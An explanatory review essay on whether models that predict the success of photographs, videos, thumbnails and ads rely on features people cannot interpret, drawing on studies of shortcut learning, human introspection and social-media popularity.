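# Do models that predict creative success rely on features people cannot interpret?

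## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Models that predict creative success estimate how well a photograph, advertisement, song, story or artwork will do with people. Researchers train them on works whose success they already know. Success may mean views, clicks, sales, acceptance by a jury or ratings out of ten. A trained model then gives each new work a score.

People tried to measure appeal before machine learning existed. In 1933 the mathematician George Birkhoff defined aesthetic measure as order divided by complexity (M = O/C). *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from that formula to models fitted to examples. In 2004 Tong and colleagues trained classifiers on colour, texture and shape to distinguish professionals' photographs from those of home users. They treated the output as an indicator of quality, although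 their labels recorded who had taken each picture, not whether anyone liked it. Around 2014 deep neural networks began to learn their own features from large collections of rated images.

Some predictors use colour balance, the size of lettering, or pixel patterns that hardly anyone would give as a reason for liking a picture. Such features are often low-level, and people often do not report using them, but neither fact implies that people cannot understand them.

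### How researchers build a predictor

Ekinci, Buhlmann and Kaiser (2026), in *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, built one small enough to follow in full. They showed 37 people the nature documentary *Home*, without sound, and asked them to move a slider as the film became more or less appealing. Another 30 people did the same with *Loving Vincent*, an animated film in the style of van Gogh's paintings. For every frame a program computed twelve numbers, among them colourfulness, saturation, symmetry and the amount of motion, and averaged them over each second. The predictor is a weighted sum of those numbers:

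score = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

The researchers chose the predictor's weights by ridge regression, which keeps the squared gaps between scores and ratings small and penalises large weights so that chance patterns in the training data count for less. They held back one segment of the film at a time and fitted the weights on others, and the resulting scores tracked the ratings for the held-back segments. A model fitted to the average ratings of all but one viewer also tracked the remaining viewer's ratings. Models fitted on one film predicted ratings of the other, with colour contributing most to those predictions.

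Larger predictors usually replace the hand-made list with an embedding, the list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image, sound or text. An embedding can contain hundreds of numbers, and none has a label such as "saturation". The last step may still be a weighted sum, but a reader cannot tell from a large weight on the 212th number which property of the work matters. This is the basis for the worry about uninterpretable features. Still, unlabelled numbers can represent familiar properties. *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* describes a model that adds up visual features of a painting, such as colour and shape, and abstract ones, such as how concrete the picture is. The features that predict people's judgements in that model also emerge in a generic deep network.

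### Measuring how well it predicts

Suppose four photographs receive 2, 4, 6 and 8 thousand views, and a predictor had given them 3, 5, 4 and 8.

Explained variance, written R², compares the predictor's errors with those of someone who guesses the average, 5, every time. The guesser's squared errors (9, 1, 1 and 9) add up to 20, and the predictor's (1, 1, 4 and 0) add up to 6. R² is 1 − 6/20 = 0.70, so the predictions account for 70% of the differences in views. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0.

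Rank correlation compares only the order of the works. The true order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the predictor's is 1, 3, 2, 4. The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank for each work and n is the number of works. Here it is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, on a scale from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the predictor ranks the more successful work higher. Four photographs make six pairs, and the predictor ranks five of those pairs correctly, or 83%. Random guessing would average 50%.

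How accurate a model appears depends on the measure. Multiplying every predicted score by ten leaves the rank correlation and pairwise accuracy unchanged but lowers R² to −461. Ordinary correlation, which many papers report, can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Its square is the R² of the best straight-line fit, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance in outcomes.

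None of these numbers shows how a predictor arrives at its scores. Luo and colleagues similarly argue that scores that correlate with human judgements, even on independent data, do not explain how perception, attention, emotion and memory produce those judgements.

### Kinds of feature

A low-level feature is a property that a program can compute from the signal without knowing what it depicts, such as brightness, sharpness or loudness. A high-level feature requires recognising content or meaning, such as a face, a landscape or a joke. *Image Feature Types and Their Predictions of Aesthetic Preference and Naturalness* (Ibarra, Kardan and colleagues, 2017) similarly separates edges and colours from objects that carry meaning.

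A low-level feature can be easy to interpret. Brightness is low-level, and photographers can see it, name it and adjust it. *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* (Redies, Bartho and colleagues, 2025) presents software that computes 43 properties from an image file alone. Some are familiar, such as contrast, a low-level property defined in the paper as the standard deviation of lightness across the pixels. Others would be unfamiliar to most people, such as edge-orientation entropy, which is also low-level and measures how randomly the directions of the edges in a picture vary.

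Features also differ in how much people can do with them. An unreported feature is one that people can see and name but do not cite as a reason for liking a work. For example, shoppers can see which garment is on the far right of a table, but they do not give its position as a reason for preferring it.

An unnamed feature is one that people have no description for yet, though they may see it once somebody shows it to them. Spectral slope was unnamed until researchers described it, and it still is for most viewers. It measures how an image divides its structure between large shapes, such as a horizon, and fine detail, such as leaves. Natural scenes have a slope of about −1 on logarithmic axes. *Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants’ visual preferences* finds that a group of image statistics, including spectral slope, helps to predict both which art adults like and what infants,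 who cannot give reasons, prefer to look at.

An imperceptible feature is one that people cannot detect even when someone points it out. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 networks that turn images into embeddings. The researchers compressed, sharpened or resized photographs, often too slightly for the eye to notice, and trained a simple classifier to recover the treatment from the embedding. For the better networks among those trained on images paired with text, a group that includes the widely used CLIP, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time about which of six levels of JPEG compression had been applied, compared with 17% for guessing. The embeddings also carry traces of the camera. Of the ten photographs nearest to a given one in a CLIP embedding, 70% on average came from the same type of device, smartphone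 or not. If phone pictures did better on some website, a predictor built on that embedding could give a picture a higher score because it was taken with a phone. The presence of these traces does not show that any given predictor uses them.

An alien feature is one that a predictor relies on and that remains unnamed or imperceptible after a serious attempt to describe it. This definition is deliberately strict. It excludes spectral slope, for example, because a sentence and two example pictures are enough to explain it.

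### Three questions about a film poster

Whether a predictor relies on a feature, whether the feature affects how audiences respond, and whether people can see and name it are three separate questions. A predictor relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the score.

In an invented market of 200 films, half come from big studios. Big studios tend to use large letters on their posters, and they also sell more tickets because they have more money to spend on everything else.

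| Studio and lettering | Posters | Average tickets sold |
|---|---|---|
| Big studio, large letters | 80 | 1,000,000 |
| Big studio, small letters | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| Small studio, large letters | 20 | 200,000 |
| Small studio, small letters | 80 | 200,000 |

Films with large letters on their posters sell 840,000 tickets on average, and films with small letters sell 360,000. If sales depend only on the studio, letter size alone still has a correlation of 0.6 with sales and an R² of 0.36. The correlation doesn't answer any of the three questions, although it would impress a researcher who had only the posters and the sales figures. It shows only that large letters and high sales occur together in this market. The table shows that letter size makes no difference to sales within each kind of studio.

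Editing a feature of a poster and scoring the poster again tests whether a predictor relies on that feature. Suppose predictor A bases its score on letter size, and predictor B on a small studio logo in the corner. Both give large-lettered posters an average score of 840,000 and small-lettered ones an average of 360,000, so these averages don't show which predictor uses letter size. If someone enlarges only the letters on one small studio's poster, predictor A's score rises from 360,000 to 840,000, while predictor B's stays at 200,000. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding features that text classifiers rely on, builds on the same distinction: many attributes may correlate with the label in the training data, but the trained model may rely on only some of them.

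Changing only one feature of an image is hard. Larger letters, for example, hide more of the picture and add edges and dark pixels, so a careful experimenter would also cover the same area with a plain block and check whether that changes the score.

To learn how lettering affects the audience, a researcher has to change what people see, not just the poster the predictor scores. The researcher could randomly assign 1,000 people to see the small-lettered poster and 1,000 others to see the large-lettered one, then count the ticket buyers in each group. Suppose there are 50 in the first group and 51 in the second. If predictor A's jump reflected a real effect, the second group should have had about 117 buyers. Chance easily produces a gap of up to 20 or so between groups of this size, so the result is consistent with a small effect of lettering but rules out the one that predictor A's scores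 imply.

Answering the third question again requires people, but in a different role. Nearly everyone who sees the two posters side by side and is asked what differs will say the letters. (Letter size is a borderline low-level feature, since a program must find the letters but need not read them.) For a less obvious feature, researchers can show people some works that have a lot of it and some that have little, then ask them to sort new ones. If they sort better than chance, they can see the feature, whether or not they have a word for it.

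So predictor A relies on letter size, which the audience does not care about and anyone can name. Letter size is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data although the outcome does not depend on it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the standard account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always stood at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. They also describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

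Ordinary testing does not expose this shortcut, because researchers usually set aside a random part of their data as a test set, and the shortcut holds there as well as it does in the training set. Predictor A would keep its R² of about 0.36 on new posters from the same market. In a market where small studios used large letters as often as big ones did, its R² would be −0.36, which is worse than guessing the average. The same problem arises with shortcuts people can easily see, such as the grass behind a cow, and with fine patterns in image classifiers that are almost invisible to the eye.

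Shortcuts are harder to identify when a model predicts creative success than when it tells stars from moons. Everybody agrees that shape is what makes a star a star, but there is no agreed list of what should make a film sell. Without a test on audiences, we can therefore only guess whether a feature is a shortcut or a discovery about taste.

### What people's own reasons are worth

If the randomised test had instead shown that large letters sell tickets, and no buyer mentioned them when asked, the predictor would be relying on something people do not consciously use. That would make it inhuman only if people's stated reasons were a good record of what influences them, and there is long-standing evidence that they often are not.

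Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, ran what looked like a consumer survey in shops. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. Another 378 people judged four different nightgowns. In both cases people chose the article on the far right disproportionately often, and with the stockings the rightmost pair beat the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part. The researchers found this effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence the shoppers with smells.

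People also make the opposite error, citing influences that had little or no detectable effect. The same researchers gave 152 students an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, some without a physical description of the baby, and some without either. The cuts changed the reported emotional impact by less than 0.10 on a seven-point scale, yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. In another test, 90 students watched a documentary, some with a power saw running in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Most students who watched an out-of-focus projection correctly said that it had made no difference.

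Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked to explain a reaction rely on a general theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than retrieving the actual reasons. The best evidence for this in the Updike test is that students who had never seen the missing passages predicted almost exactly the effects that the other students wrongly reported. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation also implies that people will be right whenever the true cause is conspicuous and plausible.

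Nisbett and Wilson list several weak points in the studies. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They may also have been right that something else mattered more to their choice. The researchers also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would have an effect were no more accurate than their subjects' reports.

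*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a later experiment on individual choices. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% on the most generous count. Their reasons for choosing the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. The researchers called this choice blindness.

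Researchers now dispute how blind people are to these swaps. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a screen, then swapped the chosen photograph for the other one in eight of each person's trials. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps on the spot, and afterwards they correctly picked out 84% from a sheet of all the pairs. Their pupils widened at swapped pictures even when they did not object. These rates are not directly comparable with the original ones, because this experiment used no card trick and gave people five seconds with each swapped picture before they spoke. Still, the results suggest that "blindness" is the wrong word for much of the effect, since many people notice a swap and say nothing. The findings hardly make stated reasons more trustworthy, though, because eight of the ten participants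 who never objected during the experiment said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of options, then reported how much weight they had given each of nine attributes. In one study the options were real films, with attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices and compared them with the reported ones. The average correlation was 0.57 for films, and 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes to rent. Other people who saw all the same choices were less accurate about the weights than the choosers, so the choosers' accuracy did not come only from what an observer could infer.

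These results fit with Nisbett and Wilson's better than they first appear to. Morris and colleagues gave participants a list of named attributes, all sensible grounds for choosing a film, and people can say fairly well how they weigh such attributes. Nobody on either side has shown that people would notice the influence of an item's position on a table or the size of the letters on a poster. A model that relies on such features departs from people's stated reasons, but people's own choices in these experiments did too. To show that people cannot interpret a feature, someone has to point it out with examples and find that they still fail to see or describe it. Its absence from their stated reasons is not enough. Models that give reasons in words need a separate check because, as Luo and colleagues note, those reasons may not reflect the computation behind the score.

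## Photographs on social media

The number of likes a photograph gets depends on how many people see it as well as how much they like it. If one follower in a hundred likes a picture, an account with 100,000 followers gets 1,000 likes and an account with 500 gets five. A predictor trained on likes can therefore do well by estimating the size of the audience. It may even be able to do this from the image if large accounts post different kinds of pictures from small ones. The predictor can then use a feature typical of large accounts as a shortcut, as with large lettering for films from big studios. Much of the research on photographs tries to separate the appeal of the image from the reach of the account.

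The accuracy figures from 2014 to 2021 are out of date because the researchers used older image-recognition networks. Their comparisons are still useful because the best ones controlled more strictly than the newer studies do for which account posted the photograph.

### Image and account on Flickr

For *What Makes an Image Popular?* (2014), Khosla, Das Sarma and Hamid collected about 2.3 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They measured success as the logarithm of each picture's views, adjusted for how long it had been online. They began with simple pixel statistics, such as average saturation and the variance of intensity. None had a rank correlation with views stronger than 0.05 in either direction.

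Next they sorted the pixels of each picture into 50 colours and fitted a weight to each colour. The resulting predictor scored 0.12 to 0.23, depending on which photographs they used. Reddish colours generally got more weight than greens and blues. The researchers suggested that this may be because striking colours catch the eye, but they did not test this by recolouring pictures.

More elaborate low-level features did better. Texture features record how each pixel compares with its neighbours, and gradient features record the directions of edges in small areas. On photographs from many different users, the gradient features scored 0.26, close to the 0.28 of an embedding from a network trained to recognise objects and above the 0.23 of that network's list of 1,000 recognised objects. When the researchers fitted a separate model for each user, small patches of colour were the best single feature,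 at 0.36.

Low-level features predicted views on Flickr, but they may have done so because they stand in for the subject of the picture, not because viewers respond to edges or patches of colour. A beach, a face and a kitchen each have a typical arrangement of edges and colours. These features are also hard to interpret, as the gradient features alone consist of 10,752 numbers per picture, and the researchers did not describe which arrangements of edges raised the score. The list of objects was much easier to interpret: miniskirts, bikinis, perfume and revolvers raised the score, while spatulas, plungers and laptops lowered it.

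Khosla and colleagues then compared the image with data about the uploader and the caption, including the uploader's number of contacts and average views per picture, and the number of tags. The figures are rank correlations with views.

| Photographs | Image alone | Account and caption data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two per user, from 400,000 users | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Thousands per user, from 100 users, pooled | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
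| The same 100 users, with a separate model for each | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

Rank and ordinary correlations were similar in these data, so squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate of the variance explained. In the first row, the image explains about 10% of the differences in views, and the account and caption data explain about 59%. Adding the image to the other data raises the total by about six percentage points. The average number of views of a user's pictures gave a correlation of 0.75 by itself.

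The last row is different because every picture given to a model comes from the same account, which leaves only the tags and the lengths of the title and description as non-image data. The image predicts better than they do. *Image Popularity Prediction in Social Media Using Sentiment and Context Features*, by Gelli, Uricchio and colleagues, reported a similar pattern on Flickr in 2015. Across users, image features reached 0.36 and user data reached 0.72. Within a single user's photographs, image features reached 0.43. Some of those features were adjective-noun labels, so the researchers could interpret their weights. "Sexy legs" and "heavy rain" raised the predicted views, while "creepy eyes" and "silly clown" lowered them. Ten of the 35 most favourable labels contained the word "sexy". Viewers could name that feature but might not give it as their reason for looking.

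The account figures may reflect more than audience size. Khosla and colleagues point out that someone who keeps uploading good photographs may gain followers because of them. The effect of those photographs then appears as an effect of follower count. Images could therefore matter a good deal over the life of an account, even if the account effect is large and one more image adds little to the prediction.

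### Describable attributes on Reddit

Deza and Parikh (2015), in *Understanding Image Virality*, studied 10,078 images from Reddit, a site where users vote on posts in themed communities. They wanted to measure whether an image spreads, so they gave most credit to images that users posted again and again:

virality = (best relative score) × log(times resubmitted ÷ average times resubmitted)

The relative score compares an image's votes with those of other images posted to the same community in the same hour. The choice of outcome made a big difference, since virality was almost uncorrelated with popularity measured by votes alone (a correlation of −0.02).

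The researchers tested a range of standard low-level image features on the whole collection, and all of them performed close to chance. People also performed close to chance when they saw versions of the images only 32 pixels wide, a size at which people can usually still tell what a picture shows. They picked the more viral image of a pair 51% of the time, compared with 62% at full size.

The researchers then had people compare pairs of images on 52 attributes, such as how funny or how beautiful they were, and searched for a small set that together predicted virality. They settled on five:

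- whether the image shows an animal
- whether it is synthetically generated, for example edited in Photoshop
- whether it is beautiful, which counts against it
- whether it is explicit
- whether it is sexual, which goes with virality on its own but counts against an image once the other attributes are in the model

They trained a network-based classifier for each attribute and built a predictor on the five outputs. On 489 pairs, the results were as follows.

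| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| The Flickr model of Khosla and colleagues | 51.12% |
| Image features used directly | 58.49% |
| People looking at the images | 60.12% |
| The five attributes, as labelled by people | 65.18% |
| The five attributes, as predicted by the classifiers | 68.10% |

In this case, describable attributes improved the predictions, though the comparison isn't quite fair to the direct method because the attribute classifiers were also trained on extra human labels. Still, it shows that a predictor can use properties people can name and be better than people at guessing what will spread. People may recognise an animal or an edited picture but misjudge how much these features affect whether an image spreads.

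In the last two rows, the classifiers' predictions of the attributes predicted virality better than the human labels did, although the human labels define what the attributes mean. The difference is about 14 pairs, which could be chance. Deza and Parikh suggest that the classifiers may have picked up biases in viral content, so that what they detect as "explicit", for example, differs from what a person would call explicit. On pairs that people had not called a tie, the classifier for that attribute matched their judgment only 65% of the time, so a feature's name does not guarantee that it measures the named property.

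Later work on memes also found differences that people can describe. *Dissecting the Meme Magic* (2021) reports that highly viral memes more often use a close-up, contain characters and show positive or negative emotion. The study's model had an AUC of 0.866, so it would rank a random viral meme above a random non-viral one about 87% of the time. Nobody had reshared the non-viral memes, which makes the task easier than ranking memes of moderate success.

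The Flickr and Reddit results differ partly because the two sites have different kinds of pictures. Flickr users post attractive photographs, whereas many Reddit images contain text, cartoons or edited scenes, and more beautiful images tended to do worse there. Hessel, Lee and Mimno (2017), in *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock*, made a closer comparison by pairing Reddit posts from the same community that appeared at nearly the same time. In the two largest communities, paired posts were 15 seconds apart on average. A model given only the posting times did no better than chance, so the pairing had controlled for timing.

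Colour histograms picked the more successful post 54% to 57% of the time in the six communities, and gradient features did so 52% to 54% of the time. A network trained to recognise objects reached 60% to 65%. On Flickr, gradients may have helped mainly by distinguishing one kind of subject from another, which is less useful in a community where every picture shows a cat. That would help explain their weak results here, but the two research groups processed gradients differently, so this is only a suggestion. In a community for cute animals, Hessel and colleagues found that the network tended to give higher scores to well-lit pictures, visible faces and dogs.

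The image and caption together also predicted better than the author's history in five of the six communities. The exception was nail art, where predictions from the author's history were right 68% of the time and those from the content 66%. Accounts seem to matter less on Reddit than on Flickr, and one likely reason is that many Reddit users rarely post. In the cat and cute-animal communities, about 60% of posts came from users who posted at most three times.

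### Comparing posts from the same account

In *Intrinsic Image Popularity Assessment*, Ding, Ma and Wang (2019) removed most of the account's effect by comparing only pictures from the same account. They built 2.5 million pairs from more than 200 million Instagram posts. The two pictures in each pair were posted within ten days of each other, had been online for at least a month, and had the same hashtags and the same mentions of other users. Captions could have at most six words.

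The researchers also wanted the difference in likes to be too large for luck. They assumed that if a user could post the same picture many times, the logarithm of its likes, S, would vary around a stable level with a standard deviation σ. The probability that picture A really is more popular than picture B is then

P = Φ((S_A − S_B) / (√2 × σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They set σ to 0.3 and kept pairs with P of at least 0.95, which requires a difference of about 0.70. With natural logarithms, that means A has about twice as many likes as B.

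A network learned from pairs of pictures to give the more popular one a higher score. It ranked 76.65% of 50,000 new pairs correctly. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, individual students averaged 66.6%, and a majority vote among them reached 72.4%.

Ding and colleagues also trained a second model in the usual way, to predict the number of likes from the image, follower count, hashtags and other features. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual likes, but on the same-account pairs it was right only 66.5% of the time, about as often as a single student. The researchers suggest that strong features such as the follower count dominated its training, so it learned little from the image. A high correlation on ordinary posts is therefore weak evidence that a model judges images well.

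The pictures that the first network scored highly were mostly attractive people, polished selfies and spectacular scenery. The lowest-scoring pictures were mostly empty backgrounds with nothing that stood out. Heatmaps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to its score, often lit up on faces, children, animals and fine buildings. These all seem to be features that people can recognize. But heatmaps show where a network responds, not whether it responds to a face or to the smooth skin texture within it. The researchers did not test this by editing single features and scoring the pictures again.

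The pairing also does not control for some influences. In one pair, most students wrongly expected a picture of food to beat a picture of a house. The user had already posted many pictures of food, and the researchers think the followers had grown tired of them. The pairing does not control for time of day either.

Riis, Kowalczyk and Hansen (2020), in *On The Limits To Multi-Modal Popularity Prediction on Instagram*, used one million posts to test how much images add to predictions when the account is known. They described each image with more than 1,500 numbers, nearly all of which had a readable label such as "person" or "patio", and included the score from Ding and colleagues' network. Their basic model used the time of posting and details such as hashtags and caption length.

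| Information in the model | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Time and post details | 0.417 | 0.188 |
| The same, plus image features | 0.463 | 0.227 |
| The same, plus account data instead | 0.501 | 0.276 |
| Everything | 0.510 | 0.283 |

The image features add 3.9 percentage points of explained variance when the model has no data on the account, but only 0.7 points when it includes the number of followers, accounts followed and posts. About four-fifths of the image features' contribution therefore overlaps with these account data. This could be because certain kinds of picture are typical of large accounts or because good pictures built those accounts, and the figures can't separate the two explanations.

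Riis and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on how predictable popularity on Instagram is, and a better description of the images might improve the predictions. The study does not establish an upper limit, despite its title.

### Vision-language models and the 2026 results

Researchers have since turned to vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. *Cross-Modal Prototype Augmentation and Dual-Grained Prompt Learning for Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2025) describes hand-made features as interpretable, but notes that they take expertise to design and generalise poorly. *HyperFusion* (2025), which is typical of the newer approach, combines image embeddings from CLIP with text embeddings, the time and place of posting, and user data.

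A more informative test comes from Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrend*, who tried to split popularity into two parts:

log(1 + engagement) = attractiveness of the content + exposure

The model's content module estimates attractiveness from CLIP image embeddings and text. Its exposure module estimates exposure from the posting time, the author's activity and followers, the topic, and the success of similar earlier posts. The researchers used 486,000 social media images from 70,000 users, training the model on earlier posts and testing it on later ones. The rank correlation with engagement was 0.52 for the content module alone, 0.65 for the exposure module alone, and 0.71 for the two together. When the researchers removed the images but kept the text, the full model still reached 0.67.

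Better image models have thus not overturned the old finding that context predicts more than content. The 0.52 also overstates how well the picture alone predicts popularity, because the "content" includes titles, tags, locations and the author's biography. The order of training also favours content, because Ye and colleagues first train the content module to predict popularity itself, and the exposure module then learns only what is left over. If a certain style of picture is common among accounts with many followers, the content module can count that style as attractiveness. The split is a useful way to organise a predictor, but unlike comparing pairs from the same account, it does not remove the account's influence from the content score.

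In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Improving User Engagement Prediction on Unsplash Using Artificial Intelligence*, Dingjan (2026) predicted engagement with 25,000 pictures on Unsplash, a site for high-quality photographs that others can download and reuse. The engagement measure combined downloads, views and search conversions. The final model reached an R² of 0.857 on photographs not used to train it.

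Dingjan looked for the source of this accuracy by training a model on every combination of eleven groups of features (2,047 models) and comparing the models that included each group with those that left it out. Information about the user-made collections a photograph belonged to raised the average R² by 0.300, text by 0.266, and keywords by 0.088. Colour information added 0.005, and a coarse summary of each picture's colours and brightness added 0.003. A beauty score predicted by a CLIP-based model trained on people's aesthetic preferences made no measurable difference in the final tests.

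Hardly any of the 0.857 comes from pixels, and much of it may reflect engagement that has already happened. People put photographs into collections because they already like them, so, as Dingjan acknowledges, membership may be partly a result of engagement. The text features have a related problem because they include collection titles. A photographer about to upload a picture would have neither the collection memberships nor the titles.

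The thesis is weaker evidence against visual features in general. Its summary of colour and brightness is too coarse to capture texture or fine detail, and Dingjan did not test a full image embedding as a separate feature group. Unsplash also selects for quality, so its photographs vary less in beauty, which limits how much any beauty score could help. Even the photographer group added only 0.004, so the account effect found on Flickr and Instagram does not appear on Unsplash, where the features that matter are how people file and describe a picture.

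*Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (2025) uses a large language model that accepts images to give each meme labels that people can inspect, and leaves the prediction to another model. Deza and Parikh's result suggests that such systems need to be checked for agreement between the machine's labels and people's, especially on the labels that help the prediction most.

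### Pixels or accounts

When a model compares the popularity of posts from different accounts, most of its accuracy usually comes from who posted the picture, where and with what text. On Flickr, account and caption data alone gave a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.8 for the final model, so the high final correlation doesn't show that the model found a hidden formula for popularity in the pixels.

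The image matters even when the account is held constant. The network gets 76.65% of same-account pairs right, so it has a real ability to judge pictures for an Instagram audience. The best available descriptions of what it favours are ordinary ones, such as faces, attractive people and scenery. Simple colour statistics predict little in any of these studies. Richer low-level features predict more on Flickr, though they may do so by identifying what the photograph shows.

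It is still unclear whether the larger networks also rely on features that people would struggle to name. Ramos and colleagues found that CLIP embeddings carry traces of the camera and of image compression. A model trained on raw likes could use these traces to guess what kind of account a picture came from. Training on pairs of pictures from the same account removes most of the benefit of guessing, because both pictures usually have the same owner and often come from the same phone. A direct test would change only the compression or sharpness of a picture and score it again with both kinds of model. If the score changed much more in the model trained on raw likes, that model was probably using compression or sharpness as a clue to the account. If the score changed just as much in the model trained on pairs, researchers would need to find out whether viewers also respond to the change.

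## Video thumbnails and advertisements

Companies can test thumbnails and advertisements by randomly assigning viewers to see different pictures for the same video or product. They usually measure success by the click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the picture appeared. Evidence on the effect of colour balance is mixed and mostly weak, and studies that measured letter size against clicks are hard to find, though people often make claims about both.

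### Thumbnails on YouTube and Yahoo

In *Engagement dynamics and sensitivity analysis of YouTube videos*, Hoiles, Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016) computed 54 features for each of 10,000 videos. Nineteen came from the thumbnail, including brightness, contrast and blur. Another 23 came from the title and seven from the keywords. The other five included the channel's subscribers and the video's views on its first day. The researchers dropped features that largely duplicated others and trained models on the remaining 29 to estimate the logarithm of a video's views after 14 days.

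To rank the features, they calculated how fast the predicted views changed when one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. They squared this rate for every video and added up the results:

importance of feature k = Σᵢ (∂vᵢ/∂xₖ)²

Here vᵢ is the prediction for video i, and xₖ is the feature, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The formula measures how much the predictor relies on a feature, not how much the feature affects viewers.

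First-day views and subscribers ranked highest. Thumbnail contrast came third, followed by the number of Google results for the title, the number of keywords, the video's category, the length of the title and the number of capital letters in it. Brightness and blur were not in the top eight.

Contrast ranks third, but the ranking uses squared values, which hide the sign, so it doesn't show whether more contrast raised or lowered the predicted views. The result also depends on the type of model. Hoiles and colleagues compared twelve types, and contrast was not among the top five features for three of the five most accurate.

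The low rank of brightness is also hard to interpret. First-day views are part of the 14-day total, and if a bright thumbnail attracts clicks on the first day, the first-day figure already includes them. Brightness then adds little to the prediction even if viewers respond to it.

The researchers also found that average daily views rose for 53.3% of videos after their owners replaced the thumbnail, compared with 35% of unedited videos. But owners chose when to make the change, while the researchers measured the unedited videos three months after posting. If an owner replaces a thumbnail after an unusually bad week, views will often recover anyway.

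In *To Click or Not To Click*, Song, Redi and colleagues (2016) studied 1,118 videos on Yahoo's video site. They examined which frames professional editors had picked as thumbnails, not which ones viewers clicked. They compared each chosen frame with the other frames of the same video on 53 features, so differences between videos could not explain the results.

Editors tended to choose frames that were sharp and still, with varied colours and uneven, detailed textures, and they avoided dark frames. The chosen frames usually contained a conspicuous object, but it could be almost anywhere, so the photographers' rule of thirds seemed to matter little. People can easily see most of these features. Sharpness may matter mainly because camera movement or a fade between scenes spoils many video frames, so sharpening an already good frame wouldn't necessarily bring more clicks.

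Song and colleagues also trained an aesthetic predictor on about 250,000 rated photographs. Its first choice matched the editors' for 1.25% of the videos, compared with 3.22% for a frame picked at random. Their best system discarded poor frames, grouped similar ones and took the stillest frame from the largest group. It matched the editors' choice 6.53% of the time. The researchers partly blame near-duplicate frames for the aesthetic predictor's poor results. Duplicates can spoil a list of five suggestions, but they don't explain the poor first choices, which show that a general model of beauty was a bad guide to what these editors wanted.

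### Colour and contrast in clicks

Azimi, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Visual Appearance on User Response in Online Display Advertising*, computed 43 visual features for 10,160 static ads and compared them with the ads' click-through rates. Each ad had appeared at least 100,000 times, and the researchers analysed two ad formats separately. Ads with more contrast, lighter images and harmonious colours had higher click-through rates. Cluttered ads and ads with many hues or many characters of text had lower ones. The researchers turned these correlations into a list of dos and don'ts for designers.

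They report that their best predictor was up to 3.27 times better than a baseline that guessed by drawing at random from the click rates of other ads. That baseline is weak, because always guessing the average was already 1.71 times better. Compared with guessing the average, the predictor's R² comes to about 0.48 for one format and 0.37 for the other, while a weighted sum of the same features reaches only about 0.25 and 0.23. Much of the better model's accuracy therefore comes from curved relationships and combinations of features that a list of dos and don'ts leaves out. Each of the 43 inputs has a short description, but there is no equally short description of how the model combines them.

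The accuracy may also come partly from shortcuts. Azimi and colleagues divided the ads at random into training and test sets, so similar ads from one campaign could appear in both. A model could then do well by recognising an advertiser's usual design. It could also use colour to infer the type of product, for example if banks favour dark blue and games favour bright yellow.

Later studies give little support to simple rules about colour. *YouTube Clips and Broad but Shallow Attention to Candidates* (Miwa and Sasahara, 2026) examined short political clips about an election in Tokyo. A preliminary comparison of the ten most and ten least viewed clips had suggested that successful thumbnails were more saturated, but across 2,429 thumbnails, the rank correlation between saturation and views was −0.006.

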